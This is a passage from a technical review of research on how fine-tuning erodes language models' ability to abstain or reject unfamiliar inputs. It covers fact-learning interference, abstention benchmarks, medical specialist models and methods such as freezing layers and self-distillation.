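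The test was lenient in another respect, because words such as "mythical" and "imaginary" revealed that many of the questions had no answer. Shen and colleagues report that the methods they compared with their own did worse on questions without such clues.

### Activations for known and unknown questions

To look for the cause, Shen and colleagues recorded the final-layer activation at the last token of each question. This vector determines the first token of the reply. They plotted the vectors along the directions in which activations for the made-up questions vary most (their principal components).

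In the base Llama, questions about common facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*, formed a group well apart from questions about the fictional contracts and authors. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, all three kinds of question overlapped, even though this copy had learned the contracts and had never encountered the authors. Training with LoRA also made the groups harder to separate.

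This fits the theoretical bound on the loss of abstention, but neither shows that the model lost the information that a question was unfamiliar. The groups might remain separate in directions that the plots leave out. A model that has learned to start every reply with an answer could also have similar final-layer vectors for all questions even if its earlier layers still distinguish known from unknown ones. A better test would be to train a probe on each layer of the fine-tuned model and check whether any layer still separates known from unknown questions.

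Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, suggest what such a probe could find in a model before domain fine-tuning. They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete 12,293 factual statements, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", and LLaMA got 3,506 right.

They then sorted LLaMA's errors by how much each depended on the subject of the statement. They measured this by blocking the attention links that carry information from the subject's name to the rest of the prompt, and recording how far the model's predictions shifted. In 1,406 errors, the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, so the model was relying on something it had learned about the subject. An example of such an error of association would be saying that Obama was born in Chicago, because his name often appears near the city's. The other 7,381 errors were closer to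 guesses, as when a model names Portland as the birthplace of someone it has learned nothing about.

Probes on LLaMA's final-layer activations separated blind guesses from correct answers with an AUROC of 93%, but the AUROC was only 69% for errors of association. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a weaker signal, with AUROCs of 86% and 49%. Mistral's results were similar. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about a subject, rather than whether its answer is true.

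A model has no learned associations with a creature from "RYFUNOP", so a question about one should produce the stronger signal. The base models in Shen and colleagues' experiment probably had good internal evidence that the questions were unfamiliar. Errors about well-known subjects are harder to detect because more of them come from learned associations. Blind guesses fell from 94% of LLaMA's completions for the least popular subjects to 34% for the most popular, while errors of association rose from 1% to 14%. A specialist model that confidently gives a wrong answer about a famous drug or law may be making a kind of error that its base model couldn't detect either.

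Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach LLaMA to refuse. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions it had answered with blind guesses, replacing the answers with refusals, along with 1,000 it had answered correctly. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to blind guesses before fine-tuning, 28% of those that had led to errors of association, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The last two rates are nearly equal, as one would expect if the model couldn't tell these cases apart.

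So 2,000 examples were enough to connect an existing internal signal to refusal. Training on a similar number of answers with no refusals could plausibly break that connection while leaving the signal intact, but Cheang and colleagues didn't test this.

### New facts and old knowledge

Researchers have also studied whether learning new facts makes a model wrong about things it used to know. The first controlled study, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used a version of Google's PaLM 2. When half of the training facts were new to the model, its accuracy on test questions was 43.0% if training stopped at the best point and 38.8% if training continued until the model had memorized all the training facts. Most of the harm came late because the model was slow to learn the new facts.

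The harm also spread to question types absent from the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming the founders of organizations. The researchers took this as evidence that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers it had no basis for.

The fine-tuned PaLM 2 answered every test question, although about 36% of the facts in the collection were unknown to the base model. When the researchers replaced the answers to the unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. However, this version of PaLM 2 hadn't been through chat training, so it may not have been in the habit of abstaining before it was fine-tuned.

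Zorik Gekhman, who led that study, later worked on a follow-up that points to a different cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) experimented mainly on a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They asked it each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always got it right and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts they held back from training.

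Accuracy on the held-back facts first reached 93% as the model learned the format of the questions. It then dropped by about 15 points, to 78.0%, as the model learned the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained on known facts only, accuracy ended at 95.8%. When they froze most of the parameters, the model learned the format but only 1% of the new facts, and accuracy ended at 93.1%. Learning the new facts therefore caused the drop, rather than fine-tuning as such.

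The same pattern appeared in two larger models, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Accuracy on held-back facts ended at 85% to 86% after training on the mixture, compared with 95% to 97% after training on known facts only. LoRA helped slightly in the small Qwen model, where accuracy ended at 81% to 83%, depending on the size of the added matrices.

Training on known facts also did some harm. Kaplan and colleagues tracked facts that the small model knew so weakly that the right answer was never its first choice before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on these started at 15% to 17% and fell to 4% or 5% when it trained only on facts it knew well. When the training data also included new facts, accuracy stayed at about 14%. For facts that the model got right some of the time, including new facts did more harm, as usual. Accuracy fell from about 64% to 43% with new facts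 included, but only to about 60% with known facts alone.

Ordinary instruction data did much less damage. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and replies in which factual content is incidental. Accuracy on known facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%, a loss of 2.6 points before rounding. They emphasize the larger drop of 7.4 points from the highest accuracy reached during training, but a developer deciding whether to fine-tune would care more about the change from the base model.

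### Habit, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues compared three explanations for the loss. One is behaviour cloning, the general habit of answering that the PaLM 2 study suggested. Another is limited capacity, in which new facts displace old ones. Both predict roughly the same damage whatever the new facts are about. The third is interference, in which learning a fact about one entity also changes the model's answers about similar entities. Interference predicts little damage when the new entities resemble nothing the model has already learned.

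To separate these, Kaplan and colleagues taught the small model to match invented places with real countries. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They varied the number of facts from 1,000 to 1,000,000, and the model learned all of them in every case.

With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-back facts about real places dropped by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it dropped by at most 4 points at any scale. This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, because the model learned a million extra facts with little harm to the old ones. It also counts against behaviour cloning, because both versions of the experiment trained the model to give answers it had no prior basis for.

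Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity to real cities in the base model's last layer.

| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
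| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The model's internal representations of real places changed in a similar way. In a middle layer, they drifted by about 5% during the first pass through the data, whichever names the researchers used. The drift then stopped when the names were random identifiers but continued to about 11% when they looked like place names.

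A simple model of memory shows why similarity could matter. Each subject $x$ has a vector $k_x$, called its key, and each answer $y$ has a vector $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up $u_y k_x^\top$ over all stored facts, and the score of an answer is $u_y^\top W k_x$. One training step on a new fact with key $k_{\text{new}}$ and answer $a$ adds $\eta(u_a-\bar u)k_{\text{new}}^\top$ to $W$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. For an old subject with key $k_{\text{old}}$, the score of each answer $y$ therefore changes by

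$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_{\text{new}},\,k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Suppose that for Milan the model gives "Italy" a score of 5 and "Greece" a score of 4. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece would raise a subject's score for "Greece" by 2 times the subject's overlap with Bergadena. If Milan's overlap is 0.7 and the score of "Italy" doesn't change, "Greece" rises to 5.4 and overtakes "Italy". If the overlap is 0.1, "Greece" rises only to 4.2 and the model still answers correctly.

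The expected disturbance to an old fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with it. This predicts the order of the four rows in the table, but not if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million random identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 did less damage than 10,000 name-like places, even though the product is at least 200,000 for the identifiers and at most 10,000 for the places.

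Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative, and the raw similarities probably overstate the overlap for random identifiers. In the earlier LLaMA experiments, even user requests on different topics had an average similarity of 0.47. The experiments support interference more firmly than they support this formula.

The argument against behaviour cloning is also incomplete. Random identifiers look nothing like real names, so a model might learn to invent answers for strings beginning with "Loc_" without changing how it answers other questions. This habit could spread more easily to names that resemble the training examples, which would produce the order in the table. Because every question in this test was about which country a place is in, the result doesn't explain why the harm in the PaLM 2 study spread to unrelated types of question.

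### Wrong answers and missing abstentions

Kaplan and colleagues define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues measured whether a model declines questions that have no answer. A model that kept all its knowledge but answered every question would do perfectly on the first measure and get zero on the second. Declining every question would reverse those results, because declining a question with a known answer lowers accuracy.

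Evidence that behaviour cloning doesn't make a model forget known facts is therefore little help in judging whether it makes the model stop abstaining. Shen and colleagues' results are hard to explain by interference alone. The companies in their contracts had random names, much like the identifiers that barely affected known facts, yet training on those contracts eliminated abstention.

Full fine-tuning on news about real people and places also reduced abstention on the nonsense questions to zero. The resemblance between "Wnzatj" and "RYFUNOP" could explain why learning to answer questions about one nonsense name affects questions about another, but a general habit of answering explains both results more simply.

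It's still unclear whether facts new to the models or the lack of refusals creates the habit, because all three of Shen and colleagues' training sets had both. Neither group measured abstention in a chat model fine-tuned only on facts it already knew, which would separate the two explanations. If such a model also stopped abstaining, checking training data for unfamiliar facts wouldn't prevent the habit in a specialist model.

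### Post-training and reasoning

*AbstentionBench* tested models that had been through more realistic training. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. Others rest on false assumptions or are about things nobody knows.

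The researchers compared models at successive stages of Tülu 3, a public recipe for turning a base model into a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning comes first, then training on human or model preferences between replies, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They also compared two chat models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. The table gives each model's average abstention rate on unanswerable questions and its average accuracy on answerable ones.

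| Model | Abstention | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 44% | 42% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% |
| After preference training | 53% | 74% |
| After reinforcement learning | 51% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57% | 70% |
| After preference training | 67% | 79% |
| After reinforcement learning | 66% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 66% | 78% |
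| After reasoning fine-tuning (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 46% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | 71% | 75% |
| After reasoning fine-tuning (s1.1) | 43% | 80% |

General post-training increased abstention overall, so further training doesn't always reduce it. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, possibly because the training data contained few such questions. Some of the overall improvement may come from overlap with the test, because the Tülu data included examples from one of the benchmark's source collections.

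*AbstentionBench* reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes models worse at abstaining. The average decline was one or two percentage points, which is small given that the benchmark's automatic judge disagreed with human labels 12% of the time.

The losses from reasoning fine-tuning were much larger, at 20 points for Llama and 28 for Qwen, while accuracy rose by only 3 and 5 points. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions from which the researchers had removed necessary information, even though the training was meant to improve performance in these subjects. The models often invented the missing details and solved the resulting problem. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, so reasoning training may not always do this much harm. However, o1 has no public base model for comparison.

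The reasoning models sometimes expressed doubt while working through a problem and then gave a definite answer. This looks like a habit of answering rather than a failure to notice that something was wrong. But s1.1's training encouraged it to write "Wait" and question itself routinely, and counting doubts in the reasoning as abstention produced more false alarms on answerable questions. The better evidence that some ability remained is that both the ordinary and the reasoning models abstained more often when a prompt told them to say "I don't know" if they lacked sufficient evidence.

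As the researchers raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of word problems and fell on another. They suspect that training rewards definite answers too heavily.

Of these experiments, the ones on reasoning fine-tuning come closest to producing a specialist, because that training concentrates on subjects such as mathematics. None of the experiments isolates the effect of fine-tuning on medical records, legal documents or code. *AbstentionBench* includes medical questions with the patients' details removed, but general-purpose models almost never abstained on them. If a model fine-tuned on medicine also failed to abstain, that wouldn't by itself be evidence of erosion.

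## Released specialist models tested on inputs they should refuse

Tests of released medical models fill part of that gap. Developers trained these models on real medical text and images, so the results show how specialist models behave as people download them. The results seldom show what fine-tuning changed, because few evaluators run the same test on the general model each one was built from. Even when evaluators test both models, the two differ in more than the narrowness of their training data, because developers often also change the answer format and the training method.

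### Medical models against general ones

In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) compared seven general-purpose models with four medical ones. They measured the share of responses free of medical hallucination, which they define as any misleading medical content. The median was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones, a difference of 25.2 points (95% confidence interval 18.7 to 31.3). MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma model, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

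Medical training clearly doesn't guarantee fewer false statements about medicine. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of medical training, because the two groups also differ in size, age and base model. An earlier version of the study compared specialists including Meditron and MedAlpaca, both from 2023, with models such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are more than a year newer and come from much larger companies. Recent models tended to start with high resistance to hallucination, and older ones, including the medical models, with low resistance.

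Suppose a 2023 model gave hallucination-free responses 45% of the time and medical fine-tuning raised this to 51%. The specialist would still trail a 2025 general model at 77%, so comparing medians would make the fine-tuning look harmful. The confidence interval can't show whether fine-tuning caused the gap, since it would be just as narrow if the whole gap came from the models' age difference.

Hallucination is also a broader failure than accepting an unfamiliar input. For example, a model that gives the wrong dose for a common drug has hallucinated on a question it should have answered.

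### Spotting the wrong body part

Before reading a scan, a radiologist checks that it shows the right body part, from the right angle and the right way up. *MedObvious* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models that process images and text can do the same. Each of the 1,880 tasks shows a grid of four or nine medical images. In 1,175 tasks, one image doesn't belong, for example because it shows a different body part or comes from a different type of scanner. In the other 705, all the images are consistent, and the model should report that nothing is wrong. The tasks come in five formats, including multiple choice, free text and yes/no questions.

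Khan and colleagues don't match specialists with their base models, but two of the specialists can be paired this way. Lingshu-7B descends from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Fleming-8B apparently descends from InternVL3-8B. LLaVA-Med-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B are a looser match, because they share a design but neither descends from the other. The table gives each model's accuracy on grids with and without an anomaly, and its overall average. The last column covers 320 tasks that focus on wrong anatomy and viewpoint.

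| Model | Anomaly present | No anomaly | Average | Anatomy and viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.1% | 60.9% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 66.8% | 43.8% | 56.6% | 63.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.6% | 16.6% | 45.9% | 57.1% |
| Fleming-8B (medical) | 57.4% | 5.3% | 37.9% | 39.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.5% | 31.9% | 34.3% | 42.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B (medical) | 37.1% | 17.5% | 28.0% | 26.8% |
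| Human expert | 89.4% | 95.7% | 88.4% | not reported |

The medical model has the lower average in all three comparisons. Lingshu did slightly better than Qwen on grids with an anomaly, but the difference is about 20 tasks out of 1,175 and could easily be chance. On normal grids, Lingshu made about 120 more errors than Qwen out of 705, which is too many to be chance. Fleming did worse than InternVL3 on both kinds of grid.

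In every pair, scores fell most on the anatomy and viewpoint tasks, which is surprising for models with extra training on anatomy. Lingshu's score fell 21 points on these tasks and 6 points or less on each of the other four groups. The scores combine normal and abnormal grids, so the specialists may have recognized body parts as well as before but raised more false alarms.

Lingshu's losses also depended heavily on the answer format. When the task was to find the odd image, its accuracy was 19 points below Qwen's in multiple choice (39.3% against 58.7%) but less than 4 points below in free text (78.5% against 82.1%). A model that had become worse at telling images apart should do worse in both formats, so much of Lingshu's loss probably comes from how it handles a list of options. This explanation doesn't fit Fleming, whose accuracy fell by 12 points in multiple choice and 20 in free text.

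The differences between general models are larger than most of these drops. Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer relative of Qwen2.5-VL, was right on only 2.9% of normal grids. MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, was right on 64.1%, more than any other model in the study, but on only 44.6% of grids with an anomaly. No general Gemma model was tested, so the effect of MedGemma's medical training can't be determined from these results.

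### Are these the right pairs?

The Lingshu comparison depends on which model was tested, but *MedObvious* calls it Lingshu-7B in one set of results and Lingshu-8B in another. The developers' page, lingshu-medical-mllm's *Lingshu MLLMs*, lists both a Lingshu-7B and a Lingshu-I-8B, whose "I" probably stands for InternVL.

If Khan and colleagues tested the 8B model, the right comparison may be with InternVL3-8B. Lingshu would then have improved on its base model, from 16.6% to 43.8% on normal grids and from 64.6% to 66.8% on abnormal ones. The 7B label is more likely to be correct, because it also appears in the discussion of the results. But whether medical training appears to have helped or harmed depends on which label is correct, so the result is weak evidence for either conclusion.

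Fleming-8B has a similar problem. Khan and colleagues cite Fleming-R1, a paper about medical reasoning, but their test needs a model that accepts images, so they probably used Fleming-VL-8B. The sample code on UbiquantAI's model page, *Fleming-VL-8B*, uses InternVL's conversation template and image preprocessing, which is consistent with the model being derived from InternVL3-8B.

Fleming-VL isn't an especially narrow specialist either. Shu, Liu and colleagues (*Fleming-VL*, 2025) trained it on both natural and medical images, with extra data from rarer sources such as ultrasound and skin imaging, then used supervised fine-tuning and a form of reinforcement learning. Any of these stages could have affected how the model responds to normal grids. UbiquantAI's recommended prompt also asks for a short final answer to every question and offers no way to decline.

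### False alarms and accepted inputs

A false alarm on a normal grid is almost the opposite of accepting an invalid input, such as diagnosing a lung disease from a picture of a knee. A model that reported an anomaly in every grid would never let a misplaced scan through, but it would be useless as a filter because clinicians would have to check every valid image.

The algorithms in the 2019 skin-lesion contest diagnosed eczema as one of the conditions they had learned, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm. *MedObvious* allows a rough comparison with base models, which the contest does not, but the clearest decline it shows for Lingshu is that the model raises more false alarms.

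Even the accuracy on abnormal grids doesn't measure how often a model accepts a bad scan. A model can fail one of these tasks by reporting no problem or by picking the wrong image, and only the first error means it accepted the bad scan. The benchmark also omits the simplest case, in which a user sends one scan of the wrong body part with an ordinary diagnostic question. In the grids, the other images show what the odd one should have looked like, and the model is asked to look for a problem.

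The two errors may still have a common cause. Khan and colleagues treat correct answers on normal grids as evidence that models can learn to abstain. "No outlier" is strictly an answer about the images rather than an abstention, but it is the option that a model trained to always report a finding would be least likely to choose. Such a model would name a faulty image in a normal grid and a familiar disease in a photograph of eczema. The behaviour-cloning hypothesis could therefore explain both extra false alarms and missing refusals. A shift in the model's prior towards familiarity would produce fewer false alarms, so it can't explain Lingshu's results.

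### When a key fact is missing

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested a cleaner pair of models on text, the 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and MedGemma. The multiple-choice questions came from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and AMBOSS, a private set of clinical questions. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, adds an option to abstain. In half of its versions, another language model also removed the fact that matters most for the answer, such as a decisive test result.

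The table gives the results for prompts that included an instruction to reason step by step but no worked examples. Accuracy is for the original questions, without the option to abstain.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, accuracy | 39.4% | 52.6% |
| MedQA, abstention on complete questions | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| MedQA, abstention with a key fact missing | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| AMBOSS, accuracy | 31.7% | 42.9% |
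| AMBOSS, abstention on complete questions | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| AMBOSS, abstention with a key fact missing | 2.0% | 0.6% |

MedGemma had more medical knowledge than Gemma and abstained less often. Machcha and colleagues report 15 abstention rates for each model, covering both collections and several kinds of prompt, and MedGemma's rate was lower in all 15 comparisons. When a key fact was missing, the abstention rate averaged 2.6% for Gemma and 0.9% for MedGemma.

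A model that knows more answers may appropriately abstain less on complete questions. This reasoning is weaker when a question omits the decisive fact. Human annotators checked 49 such questions and judged that a clinician should defer or ask for more information in 38 of them. The Qwen-family models in that check abstained in only 5 of those 38.

The direction of the result is consistent with erosion, but Gemma almost never abstained before medical training, so its abstention rate could not have fallen by even three percentage points. The 15 comparisons also reuse the same questions and the same two models, so they are much weaker evidence than 15 independent experiments.

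General models again varied far more than the matched pair. On MedQA with the same prompt, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 71.1% of questions with a missing fact, but also on 60.0% of the complete ones. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 2.7% and 1.8%, respectively. A developer's choice of base model could therefore affect a specialist's abstention rate much more than medical training did in MedGemma.

Machcha and colleagues also measured uncertainty from the probabilities the models gave to each option, using a method called conformal prediction. In one version, it keeps every option *y* that satisfies

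$$1-p(y\mid x)\le \hat q$$

The threshold $\hat q$ was chosen using 30% of the questions, so that the set of remaining options includes the correct answer at least 90% of the time. If $\hat q$ is 0.85, for example, the set contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. A larger set means the model is less able to narrow down the answer.

On MedQA, removing the key fact raised the average set size from 3.47 to 3.78 options for MedGemma, and from 4.08 to 4.19 for Gemma. MedGemma's sets grew more than Gemma's in all eight combinations of question collection and prompt. Its probabilities evidently depended on the removed facts, although it hardly ever abstained. This doesn't prove that MedGemma could detect that a fact was missing, because sets also grow when a model becomes less accurate without becoming less confident. Gemma's sets were also larger to begin with,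 which left less room for growth.

### When the right answer is missing

The prompts in MedAbstain discouraged abstention by stating that exactly one option was correct and telling the model to do its best to select it. MedAbstain reports an abstention rate of zero for GPT-4o in every condition. In another study, GPT-4o abstained on 38.2% of medical questions, so the zero rate probably reflects the test more than a fixed trait of the model.

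In the other study, *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", so that every other choice was wrong. They also asked the models how confident they were on both the modified and the original questions.

| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Abstention, answer removed | Confidence, original questions | Confidence, answer removed |
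|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 80.9% | 69.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 90.8% | 97.0% |

None of these models is a medical specialist, so the study can't show the effect of medical training. But it does show that a specialist may be built on a model that rarely abstains. Even without medical training, Llama 3 8B answered medical questions with no right answer more than 80% of the time. It is one of the two chat models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned until both models stopped admitting ignorance about made-up creatures.

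The test may understate what the stronger models recognized. A question can contain all the necessary information even when its answer is missing from the list, so a model that can work out the answer could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false. An option such as "none of these" would have been fairer. GPT-5 was the most accurate model on the original questions but abstained on only 19.2% of the altered ones. Its stated confidence still dropped by almost 12 points, which suggests that it often detected a problem.

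Llama's stated confidence rose when the right answer was no longer among the options. But the chosen option received an average output probability of 28%, close to the 25% that each of four options would get if all were equally likely. A detector that used output probabilities might catch errors that stated confidence would miss, although Tahermazandarani and colleagues don't report that average for the original questions.

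### Irrelevant and conflicting records

A model may also receive an unfamiliar input alongside a familiar one. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked models whether chest X-rays were normal, then added up to five unrelated reports, such as one on a knee X-ray or a brain scan, which a good model should ignore.

With five irrelevant reports, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 84% to 80%, and MedGemma 1.5's fell from 85% to 71%. LLaVA 1.5, a general model, fell from 79% to 66%, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only one or two points. The gap between the two medical models' losses is larger than the gap between MedGemma's and GPT-5's, so the results don't support a general claim that medical training makes models better or worse at ignoring irrelevant records.

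When the report came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, the models' accuracy fell sharply, from 76% to 28% for MedGemma and from 83% to 18% for GPT-5. Almost every model followed the report over the image. A sensible response would point out the conflict, but the models could answer only "normal" or "abnormal". The test measures how conflicting information misleads models, not whether they would refuse it if they could. Restrepo and colleagues also didn't test the general Gemma models that the MedGemma models are based on.

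### How much refusal is there to lose?

Many companies make a specialist without fine-tuning, by giving a general model written instructions to stick to one job. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works by writing instructions for 21 assistants, including one for medical scheduling. Each set listed what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, and included a stock reply for off-topic requests and examples of good refusals.

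Each assistant then received 50 suitable questions and 3,351 unsuitable ones from a general-knowledge test with subjects such as mathematics. In a harder version, another language model rewrote the unsuitable questions to look relevant. A mathematics problem, for instance, might become a puzzle about appointment slots. The table gives the results in English for some of the general models.

| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
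|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.3% | 39.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 87.5% | 99.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Llama 3.1 8B answered almost three quarters of the questions that its instructions plainly told it to refuse. If a developer fine-tuned it on medical records and the resulting model answered every off-topic question, fine-tuning could have caused at most about a quarter of those failures. Qwen3 8B refused almost every undisguised off-topic question, so if a specialist model made from it answered them all, that would be strong evidence that fine-tuning had made the model worse at refusing.

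Mistral 24B was the best at rejecting disguised questions, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the suitable ones. Qwen3 235B refused undisguised off-topic questions about as often as Mistral did and rejected fewer than 1% of suitable ones, so the loss of useful answers is avoidable. It still had difficulty with disguised questions.

These failures don't necessarily mean that a model can't recognize an off-topic question. A general model may be able to solve the mathematics problem, in which case answering it breaks the assistant's instructions but doesn't exceed the model's competence. Some of the models evidently recognized off-topic questions that they answered anyway, since a prompt that reminded Llama 3.3 70B of its assigned role raised refusals by 41%.

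## Training methods meant to preserve rejection

If a base model already rejects unfamiliar inputs well, a developer can try to preserve that ability during fine-tuning. Some methods limit how much the model's parameters or outputs change, and others add training examples that the model should reject. Researchers have tested several of these methods only on whether a model retains old facts or detects shifted text, so a good result doesn't always mean that the model will still output "I don't know".

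### Limiting changes to the parameters

The simplest method is to stop training early, as Uppaal and colleagues recommend. With their film-review classifier, stopping after one epoch would have avoided more than half of the damage with almost no loss of accuracy. On news topics, stopping that early would have made both measures worse, lowering accuracy by 14.5 points and raising FPR95 on held-back categories by 14.7 points.

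Choosing when to stop training is also hard. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on Alpaca's general instructions, its accuracy on known facts peaked at 86.9% in the third epoch and fell to 80.3% in the fourth. But the model's replies scored highest for quality in the fourth epoch, so a developer who watched only that score would have stopped too late.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of protecting RoBERTa's pre-trained features. RecAdam is an optimizer that penalizes movement away from the pre-trained parameters and relaxes the penalty as training goes on. A "faster head" gives the output layer ten times the usual learning rate, so it can fit the task before the features change much. The third method, which Kumar and colleagues' theory supports, trains the output layer alone (linear probing) before fine-tuning the whole model.

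The table gives the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score. It also includes a margin-based loss, which pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart until they are a set distance from each other.

| Training | Non-semantic shift | Semantic shift | All eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
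| RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% | 55.8% |
| Faster head | 76.2% | 31.6% | 53.9% |
| Linear probing first | 60.3% | 41.6% | 50.9% |
| Margin-based loss | 51.7% | 37.6% | 44.6% |

RecAdam and the faster head slightly improved both kinds of detection but undid very little of the damage. Starting with linear probing undid about 40% of the damage but lost almost 8 points on new classes.

The margin-based loss did better than all three, although it is designed to separate classes rather than preserve features. This may be because it stops pushing classes apart once they are far enough from each other, so training discards fewer of the features that aren't needed to separate them. Chen and colleagues didn't test this explanation. A contrastive loss without a margin had an FPR95 of 82.6% under non-semantic shift, slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

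### Freezing parts of a language model

A generative language model alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers of a small Qwen model, it kept its old facts but learned just 1% of the new ones. Training only the feed-forward layers had almost the same effect as training all the layers. The model learned 94.1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on known facts held back from training ended at 78.2%.

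They also trained smaller parts of the feed-forward layers. When they trained one part, the model learned 8.6% of the new facts and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 91.8%. When they trained another, it learned 24.2% and its accuracy stayed at 88.3%. Freezing therefore seems to protect old facts mainly by preventing the model from learning new ones. It is useful for a developer who wants to change a model's style or answer format, but not for one who wants to teach it about a company's products.

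Which parts to freeze also depends on the model. In models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training all the attention layers still caused forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues had to restrict training to a single type of weight matrix within those layers to prevent it.

On Alpaca, training only the attention layers left the small model with 86.0% accuracy on known facts, compared with 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. A judge model preferred its replies to reference answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Since the base model's score varied by two points between identical tests, the actual drop in quality may be smaller or larger than the measured 3.3 points.

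### Self-distillation

Kaplan and colleagues found a way to teach new facts with much less forgetting. They first train the model for one epoch on facts it already knows, so that it learns the question format. They save a copy, called the teacher, which never changes again. Then they train the model on known and new facts together, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\text{teacher}}_{j}\,\|\,p^{\theta}_{j}\big)\right]$$

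The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss. In the second term, $p^{\text{teacher}}_j$ and $p^{\theta}_j$ are the two models' probabilities for every possible token at position $j$ of an example with $n$ tokens. The KL divergence measures how far $p^{\theta}_j$ is from $p^{\text{teacher}}_j$, and is zero when they match. Dividing the logits by a temperature τ of 0.5 before the softmax makes likely tokens count for more. The constant λ, set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty.

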